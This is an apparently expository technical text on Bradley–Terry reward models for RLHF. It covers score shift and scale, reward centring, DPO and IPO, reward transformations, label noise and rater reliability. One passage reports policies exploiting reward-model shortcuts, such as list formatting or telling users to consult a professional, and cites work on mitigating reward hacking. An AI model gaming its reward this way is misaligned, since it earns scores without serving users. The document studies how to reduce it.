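### Over-confidence from repeated training and one-sided labels

Gaps can become too wide when a reward model is trained on the same labels several times. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out comparisons clearly got worse after more than one epoch, or pass through the data. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five epochs.

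Over-confidence could explain both findings. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. If 80% of raters prefer A, stretching the gap affects only the loss:

| Gap | Predicted share for A | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (correct) | 80.0% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2.77 (twice as wide) | 94.1% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 4.16 (three times as wide) | 98.5% | 80% | 0.85 |

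At three times the correct gap, the loss is higher than the 0.69 a model would get by scoring both responses equally. Someone who checked only accuracy would not notice. But the two findings come from different models and datasets, so over-confidence is an inference here, not a measurement. Repeated training can do more damage. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" in reward models during a second epoch.

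Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *RewardUQ* found that the benefit of model size levelled off on its combined measure of accuracy and confidence, and attributed this to larger models being more over-confident.

One-sided labels also widen gaps. The developers of Command A used soft labels, which give the loss a target probability between 0 and 1. They trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones. In the second stage, they set the target to 0.999 for the most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for trusted ties. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, for the first target and at a gap of zero for the second. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but the 6.9 comes from a target the developers chose, not from how many raters agreed.

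## What shift and scale leave undetermined

Adding the same number to all of a prompt's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and the number can differ from prompt to prompt. Calibration tests can't detect such a shift either, because they check only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Doubling the scores does change the loss, because the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. This gives the gap a fixed unit, but the gap doesn't measure how much better raters think a response is, because a stronger preference and a more consistent rater have the same effect on the labels.

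### Adding a constant to a prompt's scores

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If two reward models r and r′ differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they have the same loss on every possible dataset. They also predict the same preference probabilities, rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, and have the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Collecting more labels doesn't help to choose between them, because each label compares two responses to one prompt.

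The two reward models in this example fit any set of labels equally well:

| Prompt | Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | A | 3.0 | −5.0 |
| Write a poem | B | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| Explain a tax rule | C | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Explain a tax rule | D | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Both models predict that 88.1% of raters prefer A to B and that 62.2% prefer C to D, but A scores highest of the four in model 1 and C scores highest in model 2. A score of 3 alone therefore doesn't show whether a response is the best or the worst for its prompt, and the loss gives no reason to think that it is better than a response scoring 1 on another prompt.

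Bai and colleagues took this into account when they tested their reward models for gender bias. They scored short statements about people in various occupations and looked only at how the score changed when they swapped one gendered word for another. Before comparing reward models, they added an offset to each so that all had the same average score on the test data.

### Reward centring

Reward centring removes the arbitrary constant by subtracting the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt:

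centred score = r(x, y) − [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_m)] / m

Adding c(x) to every score raises both terms by the same amount, so the centred score doesn't change. It does depend on the choice of references, so a mediocre response has a high centred score if the references are poor.

A response's average win rate depends on how the references' scores are spread, so a centred score of 1 doesn't mean that 73.1% of raters would prefer the response to a typical reference. Suppose there are two references, one scoring 3 logits above their average and the other 3 below. A response 1 logit above the average beats the stronger with probability σ(−2), or 12%, and the weaker with probability σ(4), or 98%, so its average win rate is 55%.

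Developers centre scores for several reasons. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), earlier RLHF projects set each prompt's average score to zero to reduce the variance of the rewards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, fits Bradley–Terry scores to several attempts at one task and re-centres the scores after each fitting step, because the later stages use only relative values.

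Centring matters more when developers combine several reward models into an ensemble. A cautious developer might give each response the lowest score any model gives it. Suppose model 1 scores A at 5 and B at 4, while model 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores are then 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins.

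*Helping or Herding?* (2023) solves this problem during training by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty is zero when the scores sum to zero, whatever the gap between them. In the example, model 1 would score A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, and model 2 would do the reverse. Each response's lowest score would be −0.5, and this tie correctly reflects the models' disagreement.

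### Selecting responses across prompts

Centring also discards any useful information in a prompt's average score. Developers filtering a training dataset might want that information, since some prompts have better responses than others. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether raw scores contain it. They pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they kept the 454 highest-scoring responses (30% of the pool), then repeated the selection after centring the scores on twelve reference responses per prompt.

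Centring left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selecting by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. For the model with the largest drop, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65.

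Two further tests gave similar results. Centring lowered the share of key facts in the selected news summaries for five of the six models, and lowered compliance with precise instructions for all six.

Three of the six models learned from pairwise comparisons, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their score levels evidently contained useful information, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't reward it. This is probably because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from many pairs to give lower scores to responses with errors, it will tend to give low scores to every response to a prompt that most responses get wrong.

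The loss does not guarantee this, and the levels also vary for reasons unrelated to human ratings. In the later HelpSteer2 data, the average human rating hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Fixed cut-offs were also unreliable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, although differences in response quality may explain part of this.

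Ratings can fix the level directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. One version was trained to match each prompt's average rating, another was trained to match averages shuffled between prompts, and the third had no target for the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than those selected by the shuffled version and 0.12 points higher than those selected by the version with no target.

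The version with no target was nevertheless the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the version with correct averages. A developer who chose a version by this accuracy would have selected worse training data. It's less clear how much a language model benefits from being trained on better-selected data. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models trained on data filtered by raw scores and those trained on data filtered by centred scores.

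### Why the constant cancels in direct preference optimization

The prompt's constant also has no effect on the policy that reinforcement learning aims for. The policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

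r(x, y) = λ · ln[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + λ · ln Z(x)

Substituting this expression for the score turns the objective for any policy π into λ · ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator of π* by exp(c(x)/λ). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

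Rafailov and colleagues used these formulas to train a policy without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They substitute the expression for the score into the Bradley–Terry loss. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears from the gap:

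r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = λ · ln[π(y_c | x)/π₀(y_c | x)] − λ · ln[π(y_r | x)/π₀(y_r | x)]

The DPO loss is −ln σ of this gap, and training adjusts the policy's own weights to reduce the loss. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response, and half as likely to write the rejected one. The gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.14, which predicts that 53.5% of raters prefer the chosen response. To predict 80%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to be 4¹⁰, or about a million, times what it was in the starting model.

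The prompt-dependent term cancels only when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) considers data with only one response per prompt, where the term remains in the loss and developers have to estimate it.

DPO doesn't recover the missing constant. Because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, DPO fixes the reward level for each prompt so that Z(x) equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this doesn't limit which Bradley–Terry preferences the method can represent.

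### What a logit measures

The level of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary but their scale is not, although people sometimes describe both as arbitrary for reward scores. Doubling a gap that matches the raters' log-odds raises the loss, as does over-confidence from repeated training. The labels therefore fix the unit of the gap as the logit. Bai and colleagues accordingly treat win rates, Elo ratings and reward-model scores as interchangeable, at about 174 Elo points to the logit.

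What the labels can't determine is how much better a response is for each logit. A common model of choice gives every response a utility, u, and assumes that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β · [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)])

The score gap between two responses estimates only the product of their utility difference and β, the rater's rationality, which is lower when choices are noisier. A utility difference of 2 with β = 1 gives a gap of 2 logits, and so does a utility difference of 1 with β = 2. Raters choose the higher-utility response, y₁, 88.1% of the time in both cases, so even an unlimited number of labels could not distinguish the two cases.

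If β is the same for every comparison, a reward gap of 2 represents twice the utility difference that a gap of 1 does. If β varies, the sizes of the gaps no longer show the relative sizes of the utility differences. For example, raters might agree almost unanimously that a spelling mistake makes a response worse, but split over two medical answers with an important difference that is hard to judge. The pair with the spelling mistake would then have the wider gap, although the difference between its responses matters less.

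Separating utility from β requires a further assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight they give to different measures of quality. Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every predicted choice the same, so the paper sets the sum of the weights to 1 by convention. Choices can then determine the relative weights.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies a related problem, inferring rewards from an agent's actions over time. It proves that a noisily rational agent's behaviour determines the agent's rewards, apart from changes that don't affect that behaviour. The proof takes β as given.

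Rankings contain less information than log-odds. If developers knew only how raters rank the responses, they could cube every score or apply any other increasing function without contradicting the data.

### Uses that need only the order

The effect of a change in the scores depends on what developers use them for:

| Change to the scores | Bradley–Terry loss | Order within a prompt | Order across prompts | Best policy at a fixed λ |
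|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Double every score | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Cube every score | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Like accuracy, the result depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, so their level and unit don't affect it.

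Averaging several reward models requires their rewards to be on a common scale. Suppose one model puts A ahead by 1.0 and another puts B ahead by 0.6, so that A leads by 0.2 on average. If repeated training had made the second model over-confident and doubled its gaps, B would lead by 0.1. Adding a constant to either model's rewards for a prompt wouldn't change these leads, because it would shift the average equally for every response. Shen and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation before combining them, because their rewards have different scales.

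Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is far more sensitive to scale. Dividing the formula for the best policy at y₁ by the same formula at y₂ gives

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp(gap/λ)

The gap therefore multiplies the odds that the policy writes y₁ instead of y₂:

| Gap | Raters who prefer y₁ | Multiplier at λ = 1 | Multiplier at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 1.2 | 7.4 |
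| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 | 485 million |

At λ = 1, the multiplier equals the raters' odds. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and 88.1% of raters prefer y₁, the best policy writes y₁ 7.4 times as often as y₂. At λ = 0.1, the multiplier for the same gap is e²⁰, so the policy almost never writes y₂. With this λ, even a 55% majority produces odds of 7.4 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor mistakes in the reward model can have large effects at this stage.

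Only the ratio of the gap to λ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Developers who choose λ by trial and error can therefore compensate for gaps that are too wide by the same factor on every prompt, but not for gaps that are too wide on some prompts and accurate on others.

### Averaging log-odds or win probabilities

Policy training maximises the average score over many prompts, minus the penalty. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds that raters prefer the policy's response y to a comparison response y′, minus the same penalty. For a prompt x, those log-odds are r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over comparison responses gives r(x, y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt,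 so it doesn't change which policy is best. The result also applies to DPO.

An average of log-odds can favour a different policy from an average of win probabilities. Suppose raters prefer a policy's responses to reference responses half the time on every prompt. One improvement raises the win rate to 98.2% on a single prompt, and another raises it to 73.1% on each of four prompts. The first adds 4 logits and the second adds 1 logit on each of the four prompts, so they add the same amount to the total score. But the summed gain in win probability is 0.48 for the first and 0.92 for the second.

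When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both measures rank the responses to a single prompt in the same order, because a response with a higher score has a better chance against every alternative. The measures differ in how much they increase when a response improves further. This difference affects how far the policy moves from the starting model. It also affects which prompts benefit when a change to the network's weights helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

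Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticise log-odds because a small increase in a win rate near 100% can count as much as a larger one near 50%. In the extreme case, where every label favours A over B, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the best policy never writes B, however large λ is. A small set of labels can easily be unanimous by chance. If 80% of raters prefer A, three independent labels all favour A about 51% of the time. A separately trained reward model offers some protection because its gaps stay finite in practice, but DPO has no separate reward model.

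Averaging log-odds can also be justified. If β is constant, log-odds are proportional to utility differences, so the policy with the highest average log-odds also has the highest average utility. Going from 50% to 98.2% on one prompt would then add four times as much utility as going from 50% to 73.1%, and an average of win probabilities would undervalue it. The criticism of averaging log-odds is stronger when wide gaps come from easy judgements or from a handful of labels.

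### Rewards that level off

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing log-odds with the average probability of beating a comparison response. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than exp(1/λ). Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and all raters prefer A. The best policy then writes A with probability σ(0.5/λ), which is 62% at λ = 1 and 99.3% at λ = 0.1. With log-odds, the probability would be 100% at both values of λ.

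To train a policy on labels with this objective, they use a method called identity preference optimization (IPO). Its loss is

loss = (ln[π(y_c | x)/π₀(y_c | x)] − ln[π(y_r | x)/π₀(y_r | x)] − 1/(2λ))²

The IPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite preference for the chosen response, whereas the DPO loss for a single label keeps falling as that preference grows. In an experiment with three possible responses and one label for each pair, DPO always produced a policy that wrote only the response that had won both its comparisons, while IPO kept the policy close to the starting one when λ was large. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one of its training methods and argues that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL penalty.

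One of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments fits their explanation less well. Of its four possible responses, A beat B 99% of the time but won only 25% of its comparisons with C and D, while D beat each of the others 75% of the time. At λ = 0.1, DPO favoured A and IPO favoured D, which the researchers attribute to A's 99% win rate over B. But D has the higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60 for A, counting a response's comparison with itself as zero), so averaging log-odds can't by itself explain why DPO favoured A. All these experiments used small artificial problems, not language models.

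Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a different goal. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the policy to write what the starting model would write if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by the probability that the response is good. At λ = 1, the formula for the best policy does this if the reward is

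ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

The transformed reward rises almost linearly with the raw score for responses well below the reference and levels off above it. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At λ = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the slightly better response by about 10 with raw scores and by 1.01 with the transformed reward.

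"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" reports tests of the transformation on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. The comparison used two automated judges, a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2, and no human judges. By both measures, policies trained on transformed rewards won more often than policies trained on raw scores at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They also relied less on shortcuts that earn high scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

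The transformation works only on centred scores. When Wang and colleagues applied it to raw scores, the policy got worse, because the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores then determined where the reward levelled off. Centring without the transformation made no difference, as expected, because c(x) cancels.

Adding transformed rewards also gives different results from adding the original ones. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while B has chances of 45% and 99%. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses. If the two judgements are independent, A has an 81% chance of being good on both counts and B has a 45% chance. The sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of this joint chance, so the best policy at λ = 1 multiplies A's odds against B by about 1.8.

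*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) omits the logarithm and uses σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), averaged over several reference responses. This is the reward model's estimate of the response's win rate against the references, so it closely resembles Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' objective. The three rewards value the same improvement in win rate very differently:

| Win rate against one reference | Log-odds | Log of win probability | Win probability |
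|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| From 50% to 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 50% to 98.2% | 4.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both alternatives give little reward for improving a response that almost always wins, but they differ on responses that almost always lose. The logarithm strongly rewards improving them. The win probability is nearly flat for such responses, so training a policy on it does little to improve its worst responses until they become competitive.

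*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ignores the size of the gaps between scores and uses a response's rank among the starting model's responses as its reward. No increasing transformation of the scores changes this rank, so errors in level and scale have no effect. On ordinary win rates, the method matched the best existing ones and beat them on helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. But outranking another response adds the same reward whether 51% or 98% of raters would prefer the higher-ranked one.

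## How label noise changes the score

The Bradley–Terry loss has no separate term for noise, so noisier labels produce narrower score gaps. If raters' errors have the form the Bradley–Terry model assumes, every gap shrinks by the same factor, but mistaken clicks shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. Error-free labels show which response raters prefer, but not by how much.

### From noisy judgements to the logistic curve

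Suppose that a rater's judgement of a response is its utility plus a random error,

judgement of y = u(x, y) + error

and that the rater picks the response with the higher judgement. Sun and colleagues show that the distribution of the errors determines the link function, the curve that turns a utility difference into a probability of preference. Independent errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, give the logistic function and hence the Bradley–Terry model. Independent Gaussian errors give Thurstone's model.

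A race provides a short proof for the Gumbel case. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe two runners with random finishing times, where runner i is still running at time t with probability e^(−λᵢt). Runner 1 wins with probability

∫₀^∞ λ₁e^(−λ₁t) · e^(−λ₂t) dt = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

This is Bradley and Terry's formula, with λ as the strength. Suppose each runner's judgement is minus the logarithm of the finishing time, so that the faster runner gets the higher judgement. A finishing time with rate λ has the same distribution as a rate-1 finishing time divided by λ, so the judgement equals ln λ plus a Gumbel-distributed error that doesn't depend on λ. With u = ln λ, the formula becomes σ(u₁ − u₂).

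Multiplying every error by τ changes the probability to σ((u₁ − u₂)/τ), so a rater's rationality, β, is 1/τ. With a utility difference of 2, raising τ from 1 to 4 shrinks the score gap from 2 logits to 0.5.

A score gap is therefore a utility difference measured in units of the raters' errors, and the shape of the error distribution affects wide gaps. If the errors are Gaussian with the same spread as Gumbel errors at τ = 1, utility differences of 2 and 6 give Bradley–Terry gaps of 1.86 and 7.66. The second gap is 4.1 times the first, although the utility difference is only three times as large.

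### Mistaken clicks

A rater can also judge correctly and click the wrong button. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated raters, has separate settings for these two kinds of error. As β grows without limit, a simulated rater's judgements become perfectly consistent, but a share ε of the labels is still reversed.

If a share p of correct labels would favour A, and each label has the same chance ε of being reversed, the recorded share is

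p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

With a flip rate of 10%, a true share of 0.99 becomes 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The gap falls from ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 to ln(0.892/0.108) = 2.11. Less one-sided pairs lose a smaller part of their gap:

| True share for A | Recorded share | True gap | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
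| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 | 32% |

Even if every rater prefers A, 10% of the labels favour B, so the gap between two scores can't exceed ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't restore their original spacing, though it could if the raters' judgements had only become noisier.

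If ε is below 50%, flips don't change the order of two responses that raters compare directly, because p′ rises with p and the majority stays on the same side. But flips can reverse the order of two responses that raters never compare with each other. Suppose 99% of raters prefer A to C, 90% prefer B to D, and 90% prefer D to C. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, A is 4.60 above C and B is 2 × 2.197 = 4.39 above C, so A is slightly better than B. After 10% of labels are flipped, A is 2.11 above C and B is 2 × 1.516 = 3.03 above C. B now scores higher than A because flips shrink the one wide gap more than the two narrower ones combined.

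In practice, accuracy falls slowly as random labels are added. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on training reward models from graded preferences, reports 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench when a quarter of the training labels were random, close to the result with clean labels. Accuracy was 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random. These figures fit the arithmetic above, but they measure only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

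Estimates of label noise can overstate how often raters make mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise in 20–40% of preference labels, but it counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise. If 60% of raters sincerely prefer A, then 40% of the labels go against the majority without anyone making a mistake, and the correct score gap is 0.41. A developer who assumed that 40% of the labels had been flipped by mistake would conclude that every rater prefers A.

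### Allowing for mistakes in the loss

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula for the predicted probability. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people sometimes make mistakes however large the difference between two clips is. The predicted probability becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 0.9 · σ(score gap) + 0.05

If 10% of labels are assumed to be random, the flip rate is 5%, because half of the random labels match the rater's real preference by chance. The predicted probability then can't go above 95%, which limits the influence of a single mistaken label. When a label contradicts a reward gap of 6, the ordinary loss is 6.0 and its slope is almost 1. With the allowance for random labels, the loss is 2.95 and the slope is 0.04, so the label barely moves the gap.

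Label smoothing also uses a fixed error rate but has the opposite effect on the gaps. It gives every label the same soft target, such as 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. If a share p of labels favours A, the average target is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), the same as if 10% of the labels were flipped. Smoothing therefore further shrinks gaps already shrunk by label noise. It can still help keep gaps finite, like the soft labels in Command A's training.

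The table shows the gaps that different losses produce from the same labels, 10% of which are flipped:

| Loss | True gap of 0.41 | True gap of 4.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 0.32 | 2.11 |
| Label smoothing with a target of 0.9 | 0.26 | 1.47 |
| Allowance for 10% random responses | 0.36 | 2.68 |
| Allowance for 20% random responses | 0.41 | 4.60 |

Only the last loss recovers the true gaps, because its assumption matches the actual flip rate. Assuming too many mistakes also distorts the gaps. If raters make no mistakes and 94% of them prefer A, the correct gap is 2.75, but assuming that 10% of responses are random gives 4.49. If 96% prefer A, the best-fitting gap under that assumption is infinite, because the predicted share can't exceed 95%.

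Real mistakes may also be more common on some pairs than on others. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer the better response in one pair and 70% do in another, but raters record the opposite of their preference 30% of the time on the first pair and 5% on the second. The recorded shares are then 66% and 68%, so the pair with stronger agreement gets the smaller score gap. If raters misread one kind of response more than half the time, the recorded majority favors the response that fewer raters prefer.

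*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes giving suspect comparisons less weight instead of assuming a constant flip rate. In simulations with uniformly random flips, where a constant rate is correct, the two approaches were almost equally accurate, with relative errors of 0.381 for weighting and 0.385 for the constant rate. The paper also simulates flips that depend on the responses' features, for which a constant rate is wrong.

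### Estimating each rater's reliability

If developers know who supplied each label, they can estimate how reliable each rater is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give every rater a separate β between −1 and 1 and predict choices with σ(β × score gap). A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 clicks at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse item. Aczel and colleagues instead assume that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise guesses:

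P(i preferred to j) = q · σ(score gap) + (1 − q)/2

The first formula multiplies all of a rater's log-odds by the same factor. The second limits their magnitude, as random flips do.

Neither approach helps much when raters are already reliable. Shejole and colleagues tested their model on about 250,000 comparisons in which people judged which of two faces was older, from a dataset whose creators had already removed unreliable workers. Their model ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the ordinary model got much worse, while models with a separate β for each rater lost little accuracy.

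Aczel and colleagues found a similar pattern in comparisons of image-compression systems. They drew repeated samples of raters and checked how often each model ranked the top system of an official leaderboard first. With raters who had passed vision and display checks, a Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality did so in 98.9% of samples, and their model, which estimates rater quality, did so in 99.9%. With unscreened raters, the figures were 23.6% and 61.4%. Their model needs several raters and many comparisons from each one to tell good raters from bad.

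Both approaches require knowing which rater supplied each label. A pool in which 10% of raters always click at random produces the same overall shares as one in which every rater clicks at random 10% of the time. *PEBS* (2026) points out that standard reward-model training ignores rater identities, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets don't include them.

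Giving each rater a separate reliability doesn't fix the scale of the scores either, because the labels still determine only the product of β and the utility difference. Shejole and colleagues therefore set the scores' root mean square to 1 by convention. Their method can show that one rater is twice as consistent as another, but not how much utility a score gap represents.

### Why labels without errors show only the order

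If every rater always prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite. With more than two responses, the scores stay finite only under a condition that L. R. Ford Jr. published in 1957: however one divides the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each response it has beaten. The best-fitting scores are finite and unique, apart from an added constant, exactly when one can follow arrows from every response to every other.

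Suppose that raters compare each pair among A, B and C ten times. They always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. No arrow leads to A, so the scores move apart without limit. A single surprising label can change this:

- If C beats A once, the arrows form a loop. The best-fitting gaps are 2.31 between A and B, 2.31 between B and C, and 4.62 between A and C.
- If B beats A once instead, the gap between A and B is ln 9, or 2.20. C has still never won, so its score falls without limit.

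In the first case, one label out of 30 determines the size of every gap. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes infinite scores as a drawback of the model and gives a procedure for analysing data that produce them.

A trained network's scores are always finite, but with perfectly consistent labels their size depends on when training stopped. For a single pair, the slope of the loss at a large score gap g is about e^(−g), so with a fixed step size each additional logit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Two pairs with utility differences of 1 and 10 would reach the same gap after the same number of steps.

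Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, compared consistent labels with noisy ones. A large reward model served as the rater, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its labels. In one version, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then used the smaller models to select the best of up to 8,192 responses and measured the improvement in the large model's score. In both versions, the highest improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. But selecting the best response requires only the order of the scores, so this experiment doesn't test the size of the gaps between them.

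The labels can therefore reveal the size of a utility difference only because raters make errors, and only if the model describes those errors correctly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work that found that modelling people's systematic errors can improve inferences about what they value. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using people's comparisons only to order the items. They take numerical scores from a separate predictive model and adjust them as little as possible to fit that order.

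A finite gap can occur even when the raters are consistent. Suppose the rater in the example of 1,000 summary pairs is a language model that always gives the same answer to the same pair. The gap is then 1.386 because the reward model can't predict in which 200 pairs the rater prefers the less detailed summary, and a better network would learn wider gaps from the same labels.

### Four explanations for a small gap

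Suppose that 60% of labels favour A, which gives a gap of 0.41. At least four situations could produce this result, and each calls for a different response from developers:

| Explanation | How 60% of labels could favour A | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are nearly equal | Every rater finds A slightly better and picks it 60% of the time | Nothing, since the choice hardly matters |
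| Raters are divided | 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | Deciding whose preferences should count |
| Labels are careless | 80% of labels are random clicks and the rest all favour A | Screening the raters |
| Raters overlook a difference | A is much better, but only one rater in five notices why and the others guess | More time or better tools for checking |

A policy trained on this gap gets the same small incentive to write A in all four cases. This does the most harm in the last case, for example if B contains a serious error that few raters spot.

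### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models overlooked differences with the formula

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the utility difference a rater would find if they judged all the relevant information by the intended standard. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how much attention the rater gives to that difference. The default, η, covers influences such as the order of the responses, their format and eye-catching details. Unlike the models of rater reliability above, this one lets β and η vary from pair to pair.

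The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. If each unit of information costs κ, the best strategy leads to choices with β = 1/κ. Xing uses this theory as motivation and doesn't claim it implies the formula in general.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in utility from those that are hard because raters can't easily see the difference. A utility difference of 0.4 with β = 1 and a difference of 4 with β = 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.4. Raters prefer the better response 59.9% of the time in both cases, so minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives both pairs a reward gap of 0.4.

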